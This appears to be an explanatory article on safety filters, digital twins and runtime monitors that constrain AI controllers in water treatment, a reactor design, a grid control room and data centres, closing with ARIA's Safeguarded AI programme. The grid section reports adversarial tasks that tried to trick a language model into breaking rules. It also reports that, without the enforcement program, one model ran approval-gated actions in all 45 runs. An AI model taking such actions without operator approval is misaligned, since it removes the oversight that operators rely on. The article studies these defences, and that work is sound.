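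In *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026), a learned agent schedules address changes, and a digital twin can block any of them. The agent chooses how long to wait before the next change, between two and ten minutes, and which of two shuffling methods to use. Ordinary controllers regulate the water, and the agent never moves a valve or a pump.

The twin is a neural network trained on five days of records from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. It reads the last 50 seconds of measurements and forecasts the next ten. The experiments used an emulated computer network and simulated water instead of the physical testbed. The researchers built the water simulator separately, from the equipment's documented characteristics. Because the twin and the simulator share no parameters, the experiments could expose some of the twin's errors, but not anything that both models leave out.

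The safe set consists of three alarm ranges: 500 to 800 mm for the water level in one tank, 800 to 1,000 mm in another, and 6.75 to 7.25 for the pH. For each proposed change, the filter does the following:

1. Forecast the levels and the pH with the twin.
2. Widen the forecast on both sides by an error margin of 3.8% of the alarm range. On held-out data, 99% of the twin's errors were smaller than this.
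3. Widen it again by a guard band of 10% of the range, to cover any disturbance that the change itself causes.
4. Reject the change if the widened forecast leaves the alarm range, or if the tank could not physically fill or drain as fast as the forecast implies.
5. Reject it also if deciding on and installing the change would take more than 50 ms, a tenth of the controllers' cycle.

In the first tank, the error margin is 11 mm and the guard band is 30 mm, so the forecast level must lie between about 541 and 759 mm. The error margin appears to come from forecasts one second ahead, but the filter uses forecasts up to ten seconds ahead, which are usually less accurate. The guard band may be wide enough to cover the extra error.

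If the filter rejects a change, the addresses stay as they are. This fallback is unusually convenient because leaving the network alone is always possible and disturbs nothing.

A separate check guards against errors in the twin. Water flows into the first tank at 2.5 m³ an hour when the valve is open and out at 1.8 m³ an hour when the pump runs, so the tank should gain 0.7 m³ an hour when both are on. If the measured gain differs from the expected gain by more than 0.35 m³ an hour while the twin matches the sensors, someone has probably tampered with the readings and the twin has incorporated the false data. If the gain is within that limit but the twin suddenly stops matching the sensors, the twin is probably wrong. In either case, the program keeps the current addresses and alerts an operator.

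Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues inferred from the agent's rewards that the filter rejected about 10% of the proposed changes after training. On a workstation, deciding on and installing a change took 21.9 ms on average. The 99th-percentile times of all the stages add up to 37.1 ms, which is still within the budget.

Each method ran 50 times for 30 simulated minutes. A violation means a level or the pH was outside its alarm range in two successive readings, one second apart. Tracking error measures how far the process strayed from its target.

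| Method | Violations in 50 runs | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses never change | 0 | 0.042 |
| BALLAST | 0 | 0.048 |
| Change when network traffic looks unusual | 1 | 0.120 |
| Reroute traffic when a path looks suspicious | 1 | 0.280 |
| RL-MTD, a learned scheduler with no twin | 5 | 0.920 |
| BALLAST without its filter | 8 | 1.250 |

RL-MTD is the competing method most similar in design to the filtered agent, but two simpler methods came closer to its results. The last row shows that the safety comes from the filter, since the same agent did worse without it than every competing method in the table.

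The filter may not need a forecast. A change of addresses disturbs the network for tens of milliseconds, while the tanks take minutes to respond. A rule such as "change addresses only when every reading is near its target" might work just as well, but Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test one. If it did, the plant wouldn't need a twin to decide when to change addresses.

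Tests with an inaccurate twin altered its pump and valve but left the simulator unchanged. A 5% error in the pump's efficiency still caused no violations, and a 10% error caused one in 50 runs. A 15% error in the valve's friction caused three, and a combination of faults caused five, as many as RL-MTD. The filter also rejected more changes as the twin became less accurate, which weakens the defence while the plant appears to be running normally.

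### What 50 clean runs prove

Suppose each run has the same chance p of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 runs, this gives 5.8%. A year contains 17,520 half-hours, so a plant with a 5.8% risk of a violation in each would have about 1,000 of them. BALLAST's true rate may be far lower, but 50 runs without a violation are too few to establish that.

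Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation, or 15,000 hours of operation. That is around 20 months at a single plant, and the bound would still allow nearly two violations a year.

The comparison with RL-MTD, none against five, is also weaker evidence than it looks. If both methods were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about one in 18 such experiments. The difference in tracking error, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

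The hand-written proof for the cart covers every case, but only in its model. Tests on a real plant would need no model, but they would cover only the conditions that occurred. Tests on a simulator depend on a model and also cover only the conditions that occurred. The 5.8% figure comes from simulated water, and a fault in the simulator could make it irrelevant to SWaT. The runs do check the whole software together, including a neural forecast about which nobody has proved anything. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues state that their margins are not a proof of safety.

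Their plan for a real plant begins with 14 days in which the system only monitors the plant. For the next 14 days, it changes addresses at half the maximum rate with a doubled guard band, and it must complete 5,000 changes without a violation. That would lower the bound to 0.06% per change. At no more than one change every four minutes, 5,000 changes would take nearly all of the second 14 days.

Real network hardware may be a bigger obstacle than the water, because some commercial switches confirm a change up to 400 ms before it takes effect, eight times the filter's time limit. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues are preparing tests with industrial controllers and municipal water utilities and expect preliminary results in early 2027.

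### A reactor whose AI proposes set-points

In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025), the AI has more influence over the physical process. The plant is a 280 MW reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. Nobody has built it, so a detailed physics simulator takes its place.

Once a month, a learned supervisor receives the electricity grid's requests. It proposes a power level for every hour of the coming month and decides when to shut the plant down for pump maintenance. It weighs the requests against pump wear, because the pumps degrade faster when the power changes. Conventional controllers then move the control rods and adjust the pumps to reach each power level.

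Between the supervisor and these controllers sits a reference governor, a safety filter that changes only the target, or set-point, and leaves the existing controllers alone. In its standard form, it computes

new set-point = old set-point + κ · (requested set-point − old set-point)

where κ is the largest number from 0 to 1 for which the model predicts that the plant will stay within its limits if the new set-point is held indefinitely. If the reactor is at 200 MW, the supervisor requests 260 MW and the largest safe κ is 0.5, the controllers receive 230 MW. With an exact model, κ = 0 is always allowed, because the governor has already established that the old set-point can be held. The backup here is to stay at the last accepted power level.

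Lim and colleagues gave the governor three limits: at least 720 kg/s of flow through the primary pump, at least 1,000 kg/s through the secondary pump, and at most 890 K where the secondary salt leaves the heat exchanger. They chose these limits to demonstrate the method.

The physics simulator is too slow to run alongside a plant, so the twin is a simplified model fitted to the simulator's output. An ensemble Kalman filter updates this model to match the plant. It runs about 20 copies of the model with slightly different states and parameters, compares their predictions with each measurement, and corrects each copy. When the filter corrected only the state, the model soon went back to overpredicting the power until the next measurement, so the filter also adjusts a few of the model's more than 500 parameters. Suppose copies that predict 1 MW more power also tend to have one of these parameters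 0.02 higher. If the measured power is 3 MW below a copy's prediction, the filter lowers that copy's parameter by about 0.06.

The twin was fast enough, since simulating 3.5 hours took about 45 seconds of computing and the set-point changes only once an hour. Accuracy was more of a problem. Over a simulated year, the average error in the predicted power was under 1%, but the errors were largest while the power was changing, which is also when the temperature came closest to its limit. In one demonstration, the governor reduced the requested power and the twin predicted a temperature just below 890 K, but the simulated reactor went above 890 K.

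The governor did worse when Lim and colleagues raised the temperature of the salt returning from the steam generator partway through a day. The original twin would not have detected the change, because it measured only the core's power, which the controllers kept on target. The researchers had to add a measurement of the secondary flow and train a new model on examples of such a disturbance. The improved twin recalibrated itself and the governor changed the set-point, but the temperature still exceeded its limit, first when the disturbance began and again later.

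The first of these violations would have been hard to avoid without a warning. The later ones occurred because the twin predicted temperatures that were too low and the governor was still using a set of safe states computed for the old model. Lim and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to the limits. This is probably the easiest fix, though it would reduce power output somewhat.

### Rules for a grid control room

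A filter can also enforce procedural rules. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for transmission grid operators. An operator types a question, and a language model picks from nine tools, none of which operates grid equipment. The tools look up data, simulate power flows or start forecasts on a twin of the Greek network.

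A program outside the language model checks every proposed action and enforces four rules:

- Only tools on an approved list may run.
- A request may use at most five steps.
- Actions with side effects need an operator's approval. These are the simulation of a line failure and the two tools that start forecasts.
- Every number in an answer must come from the data or the simulation, and the program inserts it itself.

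Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models, 1,416 runs in all. Some tasks were designed to trick the model into breaking the rules. All four rules held in every run. Enforcing them took 12 to 16 ms per request, while the language model took about two seconds to respond. Without the program, one of the models carried out the restricted action in all 45 runs that required approval.

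For 1,416 runs with no violations, the formula for clean runs gives an upper bound of 0.21% on the violation rate. But Mylonas and colleagues point out that repeated runs of related tasks aren't independent samples of real use. If each of the 118 tasks counted only once, the bound would be 2.5%. For rules this simple, a proof would be better evidence than more runs, because checking a tool's name against a list involves no physics or grid model. Mylonas and colleagues name formal verification of the program as a natural next step.

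The model can also make mistakes without breaking the rules. In a separate set of runs, it chose the wrong data, date or setting in 11 of 310 ordinary tasks. For example, it once answered a question about electricity demand with a forecast of generation. Every number came from a genuine source, so the model broke no rules, but an operator who acted on the answer could still make a bad decision. Each answer includes its source and time, which gives the operator a chance to notice the mistake.

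If the power-flow simulation fails to reach a solution, the program reports that no assessment is available. Without this check, a program might count zero limit violations in the empty result and classify the grid as safe. A filter for a physical plant could use the same check.

### Cooling data centres

Data-centre cooling is a well-known case of AI controlling industrial equipment. In August 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence and selected the combination that would save the most energy within its safety limits. The data centre's own control system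 then checked the selected actions against limits set by the operators, who could take over at any time.

Google reported average energy savings of about 30%, which is good evidence that a learned controller can run such a plant at a profit. The announcement gave no count of rejected actions or broken limits, so it provides little evidence of how often the checks were needed or what they would have missed. The final check also used fixed limits and did not simulate a backup manoeuvre. The controller had five minutes between decisions, so even a slow cloud connection would have been fast enough.

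*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) reports that AI computers need more cooling than conventional air systems can provide, and that operators are moving to liquid and immersion cooling, which use more water. A digital twin fitted to an air-cooled hall would need new equations for these systems, and its safety margins would need new measurements.

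Cruzes proposes a digital twin for the related decision of which data centre should run which computing job. Limits on power, carbon and water are absolute, so a program may not exceed them to cut costs. The twin tests each new configuration before it takes effect. If no arrangement satisfies every limit, the operator has to build more capacity or accept less work. Cruzes supports the proposal with calculations for example scenarios but has not run it on a live data centre.

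### ARIA's change of plan

In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme meant to produce the kind of evidence that these cases lack. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper" (unrelated to the algorithm of that name), an AI system that would keep other AI agents within mathematically stated limits for a particular use. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to demonstrate the gatekeeper in one field by the end of the programme, perhaps electricity grid balancing.

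ARIA (2024) offered ten teams £5.4 million to prepare applications, with a further £8.4 million to follow about a year later. The archived calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page list energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible uses. One resulting project, PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, concerns learning agents that coordinate flexible electricity use at the edge of the grid. The team says grid operators have not adopted such agents because the agents lack safety guarantees, and its first objective is a set of test problems.

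In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme and moved the £18 million set aside for it to building better mathematical tools for any AI to use. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with the programme's then director, David Dalrymple, explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA saw less point in paying for specialised AI systems and more in building these tools.

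*Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds a political reason. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. Ammann, who wrote the thesis and now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

ARIA's programme now starts its applications with cybersecurity, and its open call is for software components with machine-checked proofs of their security. Software is a sensible starting point for showing what AI can prove, because a program's code is available in full, whereas a pump's behaviour has to be measured. But the programme's early results will provide little evidence of how well a model fits a physical plant.

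The programme still lists physical control as later work, with industrial processes and water works among the examples. In one possible form that Ammann describes, engineers would certify in advance the combined behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. This is essentially the Simplex architecture. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will hold another funding call for applications before then.
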